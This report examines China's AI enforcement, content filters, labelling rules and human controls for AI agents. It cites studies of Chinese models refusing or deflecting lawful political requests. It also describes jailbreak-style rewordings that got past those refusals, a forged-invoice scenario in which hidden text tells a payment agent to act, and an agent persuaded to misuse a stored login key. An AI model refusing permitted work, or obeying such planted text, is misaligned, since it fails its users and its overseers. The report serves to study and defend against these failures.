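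It is unclear how the content scale applies to a chatbot, because lawmakers wrote the main duty for platforms that host users' posts, and a chatbot produces the text itself. Article 9 of the Interim Measures partly resolves this by making the provider responsible as a producer of online content. Despite the uncertainty, officials have cited the Cybersecurity Law against a chatbot operator, in the Chongqing case described below.

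Even the largest fine in the table, 10 million yuan (about US$1.4 million), is small for a leading developer. According to Merits & Tree, Zhipu raised more than 2,000 times as much, about HK$31.4 billion (US$4 billion), in a single share sale in July 2026. The Personal Information Protection Law allows higher fines, of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover for serious violations, but it covers only the handling of personal data. Haynes Boone, another law firm, thinks the power to shut down a website or app may deter operators most, because they would lose revenue immediately.

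Some duties have a penalty clause that officials seem not to use. Under the algorithm rules, a company that does not publish how its recommendation algorithm works, and refuses to correct this, can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The Mondaq review found no penalties imposed under this clause. It also reports that several companies published their explanations in August 2025 under the guidance of Beijing's cyberspace office, so officials got at least some compliance without punishing anyone.

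### The campaigns of 2025 and 2026

The CAC launched its first campaign on AI misuse in April 2025 and split it into two phases. The first dealt with supply, including unfiled models, apps that digitally undress people in photographs, unauthorised cloning of faces and voices, and online tutorials for such tools. Officials also checked how companies managed their training data. The second phase dealt with uses of AI such as spreading rumours, impersonating others and running networks of fake accounts.

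The 2026 campaign began on 30 April and was to last four months. It covered similar issues, including model registration, safety review, disinformation and harm to minors. It also added low-grade AI material with muddled logic or harmful values, which Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) calls "digital swill".

| Announcement | Items removed | Accounts penalised | AI products dealt with |
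|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai, June 2025 | 820,000 | 1,400 | 2,700 agents |
| National, first phase, June 2025 | 960,000 | 3,700 | 3,500 |
| National, first phase, July 2026 | 6 million | 26,000 | 14,000 |
| National, 2 September 2026 | 5.61 million | 49,000 | 2,400 websites and apps |

The figures for 2025 come from TechNode (2025), a technology news site, and CGTN's *China tackles over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025). The July 2026 figures come from MLex's *China removes 14,000 illegal AI products in nationwide cleanup* (2026), and the September figures come from Xinhua. The September total for items is lower than the July total, so it presumably covers only the second phase. If so, the 2026 campaign removed about 11.6 million items and penalised about 75,000 accounts.

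If the CAC and Shanghai counted in the same way in 2025, Shanghai accounted for 85% of the items removed nationwide and more than three quarters of the products. Fifteen large platforms took part in Shanghai's clean-up, which may explain some of this. Other provinces may also have done much less, or the two authorities may have counted different things. Under any of these explanations, the national total is not a good measure of effort across the country.

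Officials removed six times as many items in the first phase of 2026 as in the first phase of 2025, and dealt with four times as many products. But the amount of AI material also grew. People in China produced more than 2 billion AI-generated audio and video clips in 2025, 14 times as many as the year before, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026). This comparison is rough because the periods and categories do not match exactly, but the rise in removals does not show that a bad item was more likely to be removed in 2026 than in 2025.

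Some of the 14,000 "AI products" are also less substantial than the term suggests. They include agents, which on Chinese platforms can be characters that users have set up with a picture, a profile and a style of talking. The violations that the CAC publicised in September included agents with sexually explicit cover images or dialogue. Deleting such an agent may protect a child, but it does not change the model that the character runs on.

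A few results of the 2026 campaign concerned the models more directly. The CAC reported that nine open-source datasets and 1,300 AI goods on sale online had been removed. It also said that the companies behind Doubao (ByteDance), Yuanbao (Tencent), Qwen (Alibaba) and Ernie Bot (Baidu) had tightened their review of training data and output. It gave no measurements of how the models' answers changed.

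Officials also enforce the rules between campaigns. On 12 February 2026 the CAC announced penalties against 13,421 accounts and the removal of 543,000 items, mainly over unlabelled AI material (TechNode, 2026). OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports that China had removed more than 98,000 accounts for missing labels by early May. In November the authorities sanctioned almost 4,000 more accounts for using AI to impersonate celebrities. ABC Color's *China sanciona a casi 4.000 cuentas en redes por suplantar a famosos* (2026) describes the case of actress Wu Yue, who said that someone had faked her face and cloned her voice to sell a facial serum.

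### Cases by breach and target

The individual cases show more about penalties than the totals do. The table groups the main cases by type of breach and by the party the authorities acted against.

| Breach | User accounts | Applications and services | Model developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Celebrity impersonators, November 2026 | Zhumengdao, June 2025; Chongqing chatbot, December 2025 | None |
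| Labelling | 13,421 accounts, February 2026 | CapCut, Maoxiang and Dreamina, April 2026 | None for a model as such |
| Missing filing | None | Chongqing websites, 2024 | None |
| Data | None | 35 apps, including Zhipu Qingyan and Kimi, May 2025 | Training-data faults found by police, 2026 |
| Security | None | Chongqing chatbot, December 2025; more than 200 services inspected by police, 2026 | MiniMax, July 2026, without a published order |

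Content cases against AI applications concern missing safeguards as much as the output itself. In June 2025 Shanghai's cyberspace office summoned the operators of Zhumengdao and similar companion apps because their virtual characters had produced vulgar material. It told Zhumengdao to fix its content review immediately and to get better at catching material harmful to minors. A chatbot in Chongqing's Rongchang district generated prohibited material and lacked proper systems for security and content moderation. MLex's *Chinese AI platform penalized for cybersecurity lapses, illegal content* (2025) reports that regulators in that case relied on both the Cybersecurity Law and the Interim Measures. They set a deadline for repairs and formally warned the responsible staff, but the report mentions no fine.

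The labelling action of April 2026 involved a much bigger company, ByteDance. The CAC found that three of its products had failed to label AI-generated content effectively. They were the video editor CapCut (Jianying in China), the character app Maoxiang (also known as Catbox), and the image and video generator Dreamina (Jimeng). *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026) lists the measures as a summons, a rectification order, warnings and strict penalties for the staff responsible. Officials cited the Cybersecurity Law, which had for almost four months allowed them to fine companies for some first breaches. Yet neither Jiang nor Xinhua reports a fine on ByteDance, and nobody suspended the apps. The case shows that the regulator can act against a large developer's products, but it is little evidence of whether the regulator is willing to impose penalties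 that would hurt them.

Regulators shut down a service faster when its filings are missing, at least when the operator is small. In 2024 the Chongqing office named a studio in the city's Nanchuan district that ran more than ten websites and offered access to ChatGPT without a safety assessment. *China names and shames agents offering unauthorised access to ChatGPT*, a South China Morning Post article by Feng, reports that officials summoned the studio and ordered it to disable the access immediately. Reselling a foreign model is an easy violation to prove, since OpenAI's models had not passed the Chinese procedure.

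In May 2025 China's National Cybersecurity Information Center named 35 apps for collecting more personal data than users had authorised or the service needed. OECD's *35 AI Chat Apps, Including Zhipu Qingyan and Kimi* (2025) shows that the list included the chatbots of Zhipu and Moonshot, two leading model developers. The complaint was about how the apps treated users, and could also have been made about apps that don't use AI.

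In 2026, the police extended their inspections further into model development. Global Times' *Chinese police find AI training data problems at over 60% of firms*, published that December, reports that more than 60% of the companies the police inspected had problems with how they obtained, labelled or used training data. More than 200 AI services had not implemented the multi-level protection scheme, under which operators grade their networks by importance and secure them accordingly. At one leading developer, suppliers handled the qualifications and training of all outsourced data labellers without the developer's knowledge. The ministry's bureau also found that most operators put their security resources into reducing inappropriate answers and lacked verifiable controls over outputs and data flows.

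The MiniMax case concerned a dangerous ability, writing malicious code. On the ChinaTalk podcast, Sheehan described the company's new safeguards against it as a requirement that came out of the 2026 campaign. According to Merits & Tree's summary, the CAC's July statement instead lists MiniMax among companies that were actively meeting their responsibilities and credits it with identifying and blocking attempts to write viruses and phishing software. Regulators may have privately instructed MiniMax to do this, which would fit the way they often work. But the CAC has published no order to MiniMax, so it would be wrong to count the case as a penalty.

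This section covers six cases, counting the Chongqing websites of 2024 as one and excluding the bulk action against accounts and the unnamed firms in the police inspections. Three of them, Zhumengdao, the Rongchang chatbot and MiniMax, concern what a model itself produced. Only MiniMax involves an ability that could cause serious harm outside the conversation. None of the six cases involved officials punishing a developer because its foundation model deceived testers, resisted control or offered help with a weapon.

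Officials chose which of these cases to publish. Digital Policy Alert describes the February 2026 labelling cases as a batch of "typical cases", a common Chinese format in which an authority publishes a few examples to instruct everyone else. All the named missing-filing cases and the chatbot case of December 2025 come from Chongqing. Unfiled services are unlikely to cluster in one city, so Chongqing's office probably publishes more cases than others do. Matters settled in private do not appear, and a short notice may leave out a fine.

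### What courts have decided

Courts can order a company to pay even when the regulator only warns it. Chinese plaintiffs have so far sued mainly over copyright and the use of their faces and voices. The Mondaq review describes four such cases.

In one case, a company in Nanjing ran a face-swapping program inside WeChat and offered paying members a template made from a person's short video, which had been taken from social media without permission. The company argued that a user had uploaded the video. The court held that a platform has a basic duty to check what users upload and found the company liable. In a Beijing case, an online shop sold books using a video of the plaintiff with an AI voice that closely resembled the plaintiff's. The shop had hired a promoter to publish the video, but the court held both liable because the shop could have reviewed the video.

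Two other cases dealt with platforms that generate images. In the first Chinese ruling against such a platform for infringement, the Guangzhou Internet Court found that the company had failed to take reasonable care because it had not labelled its images, had no complaints channel and did not warn users about the risks. The court ordered it to pay compensation. The other case concerned a Hangzhou company whose users had trained an image model on pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, and shared it with others. The court held the company liable for assisting infringement, not for infringing directly, because the company knew that infringing material might be on its platform, profited from the business and took too little care. The court rejected a separate claim of unfair competition and described the model as a neutral tool.

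These rulings recognise a duty of care, which the courts derived from existing copyright and tort law. Single judgments do not bind other Chinese courts as precedents do in England or the United States. The Guangzhou ruling matters most for enforcement because the court used regulatory duties to decide what reasonable care meant. A provider that ignores the labelling rules may therefore get a warning from the CAC and then lose a lawsuit over the same omission.

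The duty is narrow, however. Each plaintiff could point to a particular picture, video or voice, and none of the four courts had to decide how carefully a developer must test a model for dangerous abilities. A future plaintiff could perhaps argue that a developer who skipped the tests in the national standard was careless, but would still need to show that the omission caused the harm. Merits & Tree's January 2026 digest also records the first Chinese suit over a chatbot's false statement, or "hallucination".

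Criminal law is harsher and can apply to the people who run a service. The same digest records an appeal hearing in the first Chinese case in which an AI service provider received a criminal sentence over pornographic content. Most police cases that authorities publicise concern users instead. Merits & Tree's digest for June 2026, for example, lists five cases of AI-made rumours in Shanxi province and one of a fake police interview that someone generated to attract customers.

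### Is enforcement real, and does it cost developers much?

There is good evidence that officials enforce the rules. In 2026 they acted against tens of thousands of accounts, named products of the country's largest AI companies and sent police to inspect developers. The fines they can impose have also risen. The pressure led the app stores to add checks and several developers to strengthen their filters during the campaign.

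There is also a strong case, compatible with the first, that enforcement rarely does a developer much harm. Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, said in July 2026 that Chinese AI regulation had been "live and let live" compared with Beijing's earlier treatment of the e-commerce founder Jack Ma, the ride-hailing company Didi and the private tutoring industry. Sheehan objected, pointing to the launch delays of 2023 and the continuing burden of testing. But those burdens come from getting and keeping permission to operate, and they do not show that a developer suffers much when an inspector finds a violation after release. None of the published cases above involves a reported fine on a leading model developer or the suspension of its main service.

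If police found training-data problems at more than 60% of the companies they inspected, widespread compliance cannot explain why penalties are rare. The true rate among all developers could be lower, because the bureau may have chosen companies it already suspected and some faults may have been trivial. Global Times gives neither the number of companies nor any fines. Under the amended Cybersecurity Law, the police could fine each of the 200 or more services without graded protection up to 50,000 yuan for a first breach, or at most 10 million yuan in total for 200 services.

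The inspectors also found significant differences between some companies' written policies and their practices. A document review would probably miss these differences, so inspectors have to visit the company to find them. How much a visit achieves depends on whether the inspectors return to check the fixes. The published accounts of the 2026 inspections do not mention a second visit.

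## Content filters and labels for AI-generated material

Officials can inspect only a small part of what chatbots and image generators produce. For the rest, Chinese rules rely on automatic filters, which stop a service from answering certain requests, and automatic labels, which tell people that a text, picture or video came from AI. Outsiders can test both, at least partly, without access to a company's records.

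### One request and five layers

Suppose a user in Chengdu asks a hosted chatbot for help organising a lawful petition against a new parking fee. The request could go through as many as five checks, though companies do not publish their exact set-ups.

Providers usually apply a keyword list first because it is fast and needs little computing power. GB/T 45654-2025, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), requires providers to screen what users type with keywords, classifiers and other means. The 10,000-keyword library it describes must include at least 200 keywords for each of the eight risks under "socialist core values" and at least 100 for each of the nine kinds of discrimination. These minimums total 2,500, so the provider decides what the other 7,500 cover. A keyword list misses forbidden subjects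 described in other words, and it can block harmless questions, such as a student's question about a banned organisation.

An input classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, can recognise a petition even if the user never types the word. But it performs poorly on requests unlike its training examples, and it may mistake a question about extremism for support. The standard also requires providers to announce a limit on repeated "illegal or unhealthy" inputs and suspend service to anyone who exceeds it.

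The model itself comes next. Its developer has trained it to refuse certain requests. Under the standard, it must refuse obviously extreme questions and obvious attempts to obtain illegal content, and must answer everything else, which ought to include requests for help with a lawful petition. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked Moonshot's Kimi for help with such a petition. Kimi supplied a detailed plan for a Canadian city, but when the researchers changed only the place names to Chinese ones, it refused and pointed the user to official channels.

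If the model does answer, an output filter checks the text. Article 10 of the deep synthesis rules requires providers to review users' inputs and the results, by technical means or by hand. For models that run on a phone or another device, GB/T 45654-2025 adds a built-in keyword check that updates when the device goes online. Filters on the server can interrupt or overwrite an answer in DeepSeek's official app, according to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026). An output filter can catch harmful text produced by an innocent-looking question, but it may still misclassify a report about a protest as a call to join one.

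Human reviewers will probably never see the petition request. The standard calls for monitoring staff in proportion to the size of the service, and their listed duties are to follow national policy and analyse complaints. Their work improves the filters for later users. People are more closely involved before release, since at least one reviewer must approve every item that annotators prepare for safety training.

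### How often Chinese models refuse

Measured refusal rates depend heavily on the questions. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations. Many concerned events and people the government had censored. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%, while the five American models refused less than 3% of the time. The difference between the Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics.

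The results are quite different across a wider range of social issues. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that between July and September 2025, DeepSeek refused 2.5% of the time in English and 2.7% in Chinese. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused more often, at 3.9%. DeepSeek's refusals were concentrated on subjects such as free speech in China and the persecution of intellectuals, so a user who never asks about Chinese politics may hardly notice the restrictions.

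Neither comparison proves that regulation caused the refusals. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in Pan and Xu's sample from before the Interim Measures took effect, had by far the lowest refusal rate of the four. This suggests regulation had an effect, but it is only one model, and Pan and Xu caution against a causal reading. A refusal also may not be censorship. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that models from Chinese companies refused more questions about Chinese political figures than about others, but some apparent refusals were only statements that the model had no information about the person.

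The experiment by Liu and colleagues avoids some of these problems by changing only the place in each request. They wrote 216 requests about lawful, non-violent politics and set them in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. The Chinese models were Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6. The table gives the share of English requests that each group of models refused.

| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
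|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

A model that was merely cautious about politics would refuse at similar rates in all three settings. Requests for help in mobilising people also raised the Chinese models' refusal rate by 27 percentage points, compared with 15 for an anti-government position. The models refused more than half of the requests to organise people in support of a government. This pattern resembles the filing condition of "social mobilisation capacity", although the experiment cannot establish where the models' behaviour came from.

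Across the three settings, the models also refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. When the researchers asked the models only to classify such requests, three of the four correctly labelled 95% of them as non-mobilising, so misclassification does not explain the refusals. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers may make their models refuse too much because a missed violation could harm the developer more than an unhelpful answer. The national standard's test for excessive refusals should limit this, but a provider can leave awkward questions out of the test.

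Restriction also takes forms that are harder to count than refusals, such as deflections and inaccurate answers. In Chinese, 23% of the models' answers to political requests were deflections, such as advice to use official channels, compared with 2% in English. Pan and Xu found that about 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist.

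### In the weights or on the server

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the developer's server filters, so any censorship that remains must come from the weights. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, found such censorship in DeepSeek-R1. They collected about 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but that three American models did not treat as unsafe. R1 gave a stock answer favourable to China to 97% of these prompts and refused to answer the rest. Because they kept only prompts that triggered censorship, the collection cannot show how common it is.

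R1 skipped its usual written reasoning in all these cases, but in others it reasoned first and then left material out of its answer. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared R1's reasoning with its final answers on the 99 topics it censored most often. For nearly all of them, the reasoning contained more of the sensitive keywords than the answer did. This may be partly because the reasoning is often longer than the answer.

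Any filtering that the hosted service adds is harder to measure. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports censorship in 74% of cases when researchers ran the open-weight model Qwen3-8B on a set of adversarial questions. Several hosted Qwen models returned too many errors to be usable, which is consistent with an extra filter on the server but does not prove one exists. A clean measurement would put the same questions to the same version of a model with and without the hosted service.

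The same paper found that Qwen's outright refusals fell to zero in Qwen3.5, while the slant of its answers rose to the top of the paper's scale. An auditor who counted only refusals would conclude that the model had become more open. Training data can also produce a slant without any server filter. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), published in Nature, reports that an open-weight model gave more positive answers about China's institutions and leaders after additional training on Chinese state media.

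An operator can tighten a server filter for every user at once, which gives it control over the service but doesn't change the underlying model. Refusal training does change the model, but not reliably. In a preliminary test with 144 requests about authoritarian politics, Liu and colleagues used software to search for rewordings of the English requests that Chinese models had refused. The software obtained the content in 74.5% of cases, and the models that refused most often were not the hardest to bypass. Naseh and colleagues bypassed the censorship of a locally run R1 in about 98% of their samples.

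This weakness may be tolerable for censorship, because a filter that discourages most people from pursuing a subject has largely achieved its purpose, even if a determined few get through. But if the forbidden answer would help someone build a weapon, those few are the most important people to stop.

### The visible label and the hidden one

Labels address material that may be lawful but could mislead people about where it came from. Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026) describes a guesthouse owner in Lanzhou who posted an AI-generated video of his "new Maybach" in August 2025, after which old friends called to ask him for loans. The labelling measures took effect in September 2025.

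The *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), in AGORA's English text, require visible labels from services whose output could confuse or mislead the public. The mandatory standard GB 45438-2025 specifies the label's form and lists typical services, including chatbots, voice cloning, face swapping and image, music and video generators. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, a picture needs text at its edge or corner saying that AI generated or synthesised it. The characters must be at least 5% as high as the picture's shortest side, which is 50 pixels for a picture of 1,000 by 1,500 pixels. Video needs text of the same relative size for at least two seconds, starting from the first frame. Audio can carry a spoken notice or the rhythm short-long-short-short, which is Morse code for "AI".

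A provider may give users a file without the visible label if they ask for it and the service agreement sets out their own duty to label the material. The provider must keep the relevant logs for at least six months. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), a study from the Oxford China Policy Lab, reports that ByteDance's Dreamina has turned this exception into a paid feature by adding a watermark only for free users.

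The hidden label has no such exception. It is a short metadata record in the file's header, under a field named "AIGC". The record indicates whether AI made the content and includes the provider's name or code and a unique number for the item. A platform that distributes the file adds its own name and number. Providers may also use a reserved field to protect the record against tampering.

The record can be lost because it is stored in the file header rather than in the picture itself. A screenshot creates a new file without the record. Converting the format, exporting from an editing program or uploading to another platform can also remove it, often without the user intending it. Tamper protection does not help once the whole record is gone. A digital watermark in the image or sound itself can survive more kinds of copying, but the measures only encourage watermarks and the standard leaves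 them optional. Strong compression or deliberate alteration can also destroy a watermark.

### What a platform must do with an upload

Article 6 of the measures tells platforms how to treat a file according to the evidence they find.

| Evidence | Notice beside the content | Value in the metadata |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden label present | AI-generated | 1 |
| No hidden label, but the user declares AI | Possibly AI-generated | 2 |
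| Neither, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI | Suspected AI-generated | 3 |
| None of these | No notice required | None |

Unlabelled material can get through in the case shown in the last row. Foreign generators have no duty to write the Chinese record, and ChinaTalk's *Seedance, Kling and the Chinese AI Video Ecosystem* reports that clips from OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo were popular on Chinese platforms. If the user doesn't disclose that a clip is AI-generated, the platform must rely on detection software and human reviewers. OCPL cites a test in which commercial detectors scored 91% on fully AI-generated images but only 55% on real images that AI had partly altered. Neither the measures nor GB 45438-2025 sets a minimum detection rate.

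A platform that sets its detector to catch more AI-generated posts will also wrongly flag more posts made by people. Xiaohongshu receives over 9 million posts a day. If people made 8 million of them and the detector wrongly flagged 1% of those, it would mislabel 80,000 posts every day. Digital artists in China have often complained about such mistakes, and some now livestream their work to prove that they made it themselves.

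In 2026 the CAC shifted more of the labeling to uploaders. After a trial on 12 platforms, it told all platforms to make users choose a label before they publish a short video (Global Times, *China rolls out short-video labeling rules to boost industry devt*). The six choices include "Contains AI-generated content" and "No labeling needed". This step reminds people who forget or do not know the rule, but someone who wants to deceive can choose the wrong label. Since 1 September, makers of AI-generated micro-dramas have also had to put a notice in every episode (HKCNA, *中國9月起施行新規*, 2026).

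Some deceptive pictures never appear on a public feed. A CCTV report, *网店3个月内遭遇9起AI造假退款!强制标识背后的两难困局*, describes a fruit seller in Jiaxing who received nine refund claims in three months, each with photographs of rotten or damaged oranges. The seller's daughter noticed what looked like the remains of a cropped watermark in one photograph. The shopping platform said it could not tell whether AI had made the picture.

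### How much AI material carries a label

No published audit appears to measure what share of AI material on Chinese platforms carries a label. ChinaTalk found many unlabelled AI videos in February 2026, and OCPL still found many on WeChat and Xiaohongshu in early June, after the year's main campaign had begun. Both were looking for unlabelled material rather than taking a sample. Official figures confirm that many labels were missing. Six platforms added labels to more than 600,000 short videos in about a month, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace regulator tightens rules on short-form video content labeling* (2026). But that total includes staged and fictional videos, and the report does not give the number of videos the platforms checked.

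Researchers have measured how much AI content is labeled on platforms outside China. In *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), 58% of the AI content on TikTok had no label in a first round of data collection and 41% had none in a second. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) cites another study in which 52% of YouTube Shorts and 38% of TikTok videos with AI hashtags carried a platform label. Chinese platforms may label more of their AI content because they are required to, but these figures do not cover them.

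A better test would start with files whose origin is known. For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a journalist made more than 200 images and videos with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools and posted them on five platforms, which labelled them inconsistently. Someone could repeat this in China with domestic and foreign generators, using both original files and ordinary copies. The results would show whether labels are missing because the generator never added them, because the metadata was lost on the way or because the platform ignored it.

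Labels give officials a way to trace AI-generated material back to the provider and, through the provider's logs, perhaps to the user. This gives them some control over the people who publish such material, mainly those who do not try to hide its origin. Even perfect labelling would not change the model itself, so a video generator could still make the same fake speech.

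## Human control of AI agents: permissions, approval and shutdown

Filters and labels deal with the text and pictures that a model produces. An AI agent also sends emails, deletes files and pays bills, and a label cannot reverse a mistaken payment. Chinese documents on agents therefore concentrate on who may authorise an action and who can stop it. Officials and scholars call this human control, but they use the term for several things.

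### What "human control" means

Article 9 of *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), one of the scholars' proposals for an AI law, is titled "Principle of Human Intervention", but it would require less than that title suggests. Developers and providers would have to assess and explain safety risks and set up human supervision and audit mechanisms. An audit can take place months after the event, and the article would not require that a person be able to stop a system while it is running.

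Under Article 35 of the same draft, if an AI product may significantly affect someone's rights, that person could demand an explanation, reject a decision that AI made alone and have the provider redo it with human participation. The draft has no legal force, but Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law already gives individuals a similar right to refuse some fully automated decisions after they are made.

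Under the ethics review measures, a committee considers controllability before a project starts. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), an issue of the research group Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, reports that the final measures dropped the phrase "where conditions permit" from the requirement for ethics committees. Two Chinese institutes announced plans for supporting standards on risk assessment and review procedures. Until those standards exist, each committee probably has a lot of freedom to decide what counts as controllable.

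Item 6 of the May 2026 opinions on agents, translated in full in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, divides decisions into those only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation and those the agent may make alone. Even when the agent decides alone, the user is to keep the right to know and the final say.

For an agent that takes fifty steps to finish a task, a final say could mean that the user approves each important step in advance, watches and interrupts, or reverses the result afterwards. Reversal is enough for a change to a draft document, but it may be impossible for a bank transfer. The opinions do not specify which method to use. A voluntary pact that 20 organisations, including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba, published in November 2026 is worded more narrowly. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026), it promises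 users final control over "important matters", which leaves open who decides what is important.

Framework 3.0 has the broadest aim. One of TC260's five principles is that AI should always remain under human control, and the framework lists laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response as the means. Control in this sense involves the whole society, and a user's ability to stop a system is only a small part of it.

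Officials have been cautious about requiring a human to step in. An early draft of the companion chatbot measures would have required a person to take over in emergencies, such as a user talking about suicide, but AI Safety in China notes that the final text requires only "necessary intervention measures".

### The controls on an agent that pays an invoice

Appendix 2 of Framework 3.0 is a risk management framework for agents. A commentary in the South Korean outlet OhmyNews, *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (2026), compares it to a personnel system. Each agent receives a unique identity and the minimum permissions, and a person approves its high-risk operations. When an agent is taken out of service, the operator withdraws its credentials. The May opinions also cover tracing what an agent did, interrupting it and recovering from its mistakes.

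Suppose a furniture maker in Foshan tells an agent to pay a timber supplier's invoice for 48,000 yuan. The agent has to open the PDF, look up the supplier, fill in a transfer and send it to the bank. But a fraudster has replaced the invoice with a copy that shows a different account number and contains hidden text telling the agent to treat the payment as urgent. A legal analysis on Mondaq lists both forged invoices and hidden instructions in PDFs among the common ways to mislead an agent.

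The bank first needs to know which agent is making the request. To prove its identity, the agent's software signs each request with a private cryptographic key, and the bank checks the signature with the matching public key. A name or number is not enough because anyone can copy it. The company that deploys the agent would normally issue the keys and record which employee the agent works for. An inspector could pick an old payment at random and ask the company to show which agent made it and on whose behalf.

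China has begun to build a national system for such identities. On 26 June 2026 the State Administration for Market Regulation announced GB/Z 185-2026, a seven-part standard for connecting agents. UDN's *大陸發布首套智能體互聯國家標準 擬建立Agent「數位身分證」* (2026) explains that parts 2 and 3 give each agent an identity code and a way to verify it. The other parts set out the overall architecture and how agents describe their abilities, find each other, cooperate and call tools. The standard has commercial as well as safety motives. *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列7项国家标准发布* (赵, 2026) reports that companies should be able to reuse standard components and bring products to market sooner.

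At a meeting in Beijing on 21 July, the organisers issued the first identity codes to more than 2,000 agents in key industries, according to the Hong Kong financial news service etnet, *智能體互聯國家標準應用推進* (2026). The identity-code standard is labelled GB/Z, which marks a guiding document. This is weaker than a recommended standard, so a company breaks no rule by running an agent without an identity code. That may change, because etnet reported in June that the regulator plans to make the standard mandatory at a suitable time. The regulator also plans to speed up work on standards for auditing agents, according to the same report.

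An agent's identity does not show what it is allowed to do. China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for standards on agent identifiers, but Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook* points out that the plan does not yet prescribe how an agent will prove its authority to act for a user. In the invoice case, authority matters more than identity. The agent does belong to the furniture maker, but the bank has to know whether the agent may send 48,000 yuan to this account.

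Least privilege means that an agent receives only the access its task needs. The company could let the agent read invoices and prepare transfers of up to 50,000 yuan to suppliers already on a list, but not let it add or change an account number. The fraud would then fail even if the agent treated the invoice as genuine. The payment system has to enforce the limit, because hidden text in an invoice may override a limit that exists only in the agent's prompt. LatticeFlow, a company that tests AI systems, has restated Singapore's official guidance on agents as a list of controls, which specifies enforcement through authentication and authorisation "rather than instructions".

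The company's IT staff would usually set these permissions, while the bank applies its own limits. To check the permissions, an inspector could use the agent's credentials in a test copy of the payment system and try to add a new payee. The system should block the attempt, whatever the agent's prompt contains. Responsibility is harder to assign when the model, the agent software and the payment tool come from different firms. Singapore's media regulator, IMDA, warns that this can diffuse accountability and advises organisations to define each party's responsibilities.

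Human approval is a second barrier for actions that the permissions allow but that could still do serious harm. The company might require it for any payment above 10,000 yuan. The payment system then has to hold the transfer until an employee approves it with credentials that the agent cannot use. It should also tie the approval to the exact account and amount, so that any later change cancels it. The employee needs to see the invoice next to the supplier's existing record, not just the agent's summary, which may repeat the false account number.

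Mondaq describes a case in which an AI finance assistant, misled by a forged invoice, recommends an urgent payment, and a manager approves it because its explanation sounds convincing. The records would show a human decision, which makes the agent's part harder to prove, and an inspector who read only the approval records would find nothing wrong. A better check is to include forged invoices in a test run and count how many the staff approve.

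A log should record what the agent read, which tools it called, what the payment system allowed and who approved the result. The operator has to store it where the agent can add entries but cannot edit them. The May opinions propose exploring blockchain for this in key settings. An inspector can use a blockchain to detect later changes to an entry, but not to confirm that the entry was true in the first place. The inspector should therefore compare the company's log with the bank's record of transfers. Good logs also protect the company. Mondaq warns that a firm unable to prove where an operation came from may be at a disadvantage in a dispute.

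Monitoring uses the same records while the task is still running. Software might detect that the account number on the invoice differs from the one on file and pause the transfer. The signatories of the November pact promised a similar circuit breaker that cuts off an agent when its behaviour is abnormal.

To interrupt an agent, an operator needs a stop command that works without the agent's cooperation. The operator must be able to end the agent's processes, cancel its access to tools and freeze any queued payments. The command must also reach any other agents that have taken on part of the work. An inspector can test all this by giving the command mid-task and measuring how long the agent continues to act.

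Recovery is often the weakest part. Once the bank has settled the transfer, stopping the agent does not return the money, and the company has to ask the bank or the recipient for it. Holding large payments in the account for an hour would give the stop command a chance to work, but it would slow business.

The last control applies when the company replaces the agent. OhmyNews reports that Appendix 2 requires the operator to withdraw the agent's credentials and clean up any processes still running. Old credentials are dangerous because they still work and nobody is monitoring their use. In one example on Mondaq, an agent used by an administrator keeps a login key in its memory, and an ordinary user later persuades the agent to use the key to create an unauthorised account. This control is the easiest to inspect, because an inspector can compare the list of retired agents with the list of active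 keys, then try some of the old keys.

### When a person is really in control

Even with all these controls, an employee may still approve every request. For approval to be effective, the employee needs time to think, some information from a source other than the agent, and the authority to refuse. The system must also be built so that the agent cannot take an action the employee has refused.

Time is the easiest to measure. If the furniture maker's agents send 200 payments a day for approval and a proper check takes five minutes, the checks take almost 17 hours. A single employee will soon be approving payments without reading them. The company can hire more people or ask for approval less often, but asking less often means relying more on the permissions. Inspectors could look at how long each approval took and how often staff refused. A refusal rate near zero may mean that the agent is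 excellent or that staff aren't checking, and the test with forged invoices helps show which.

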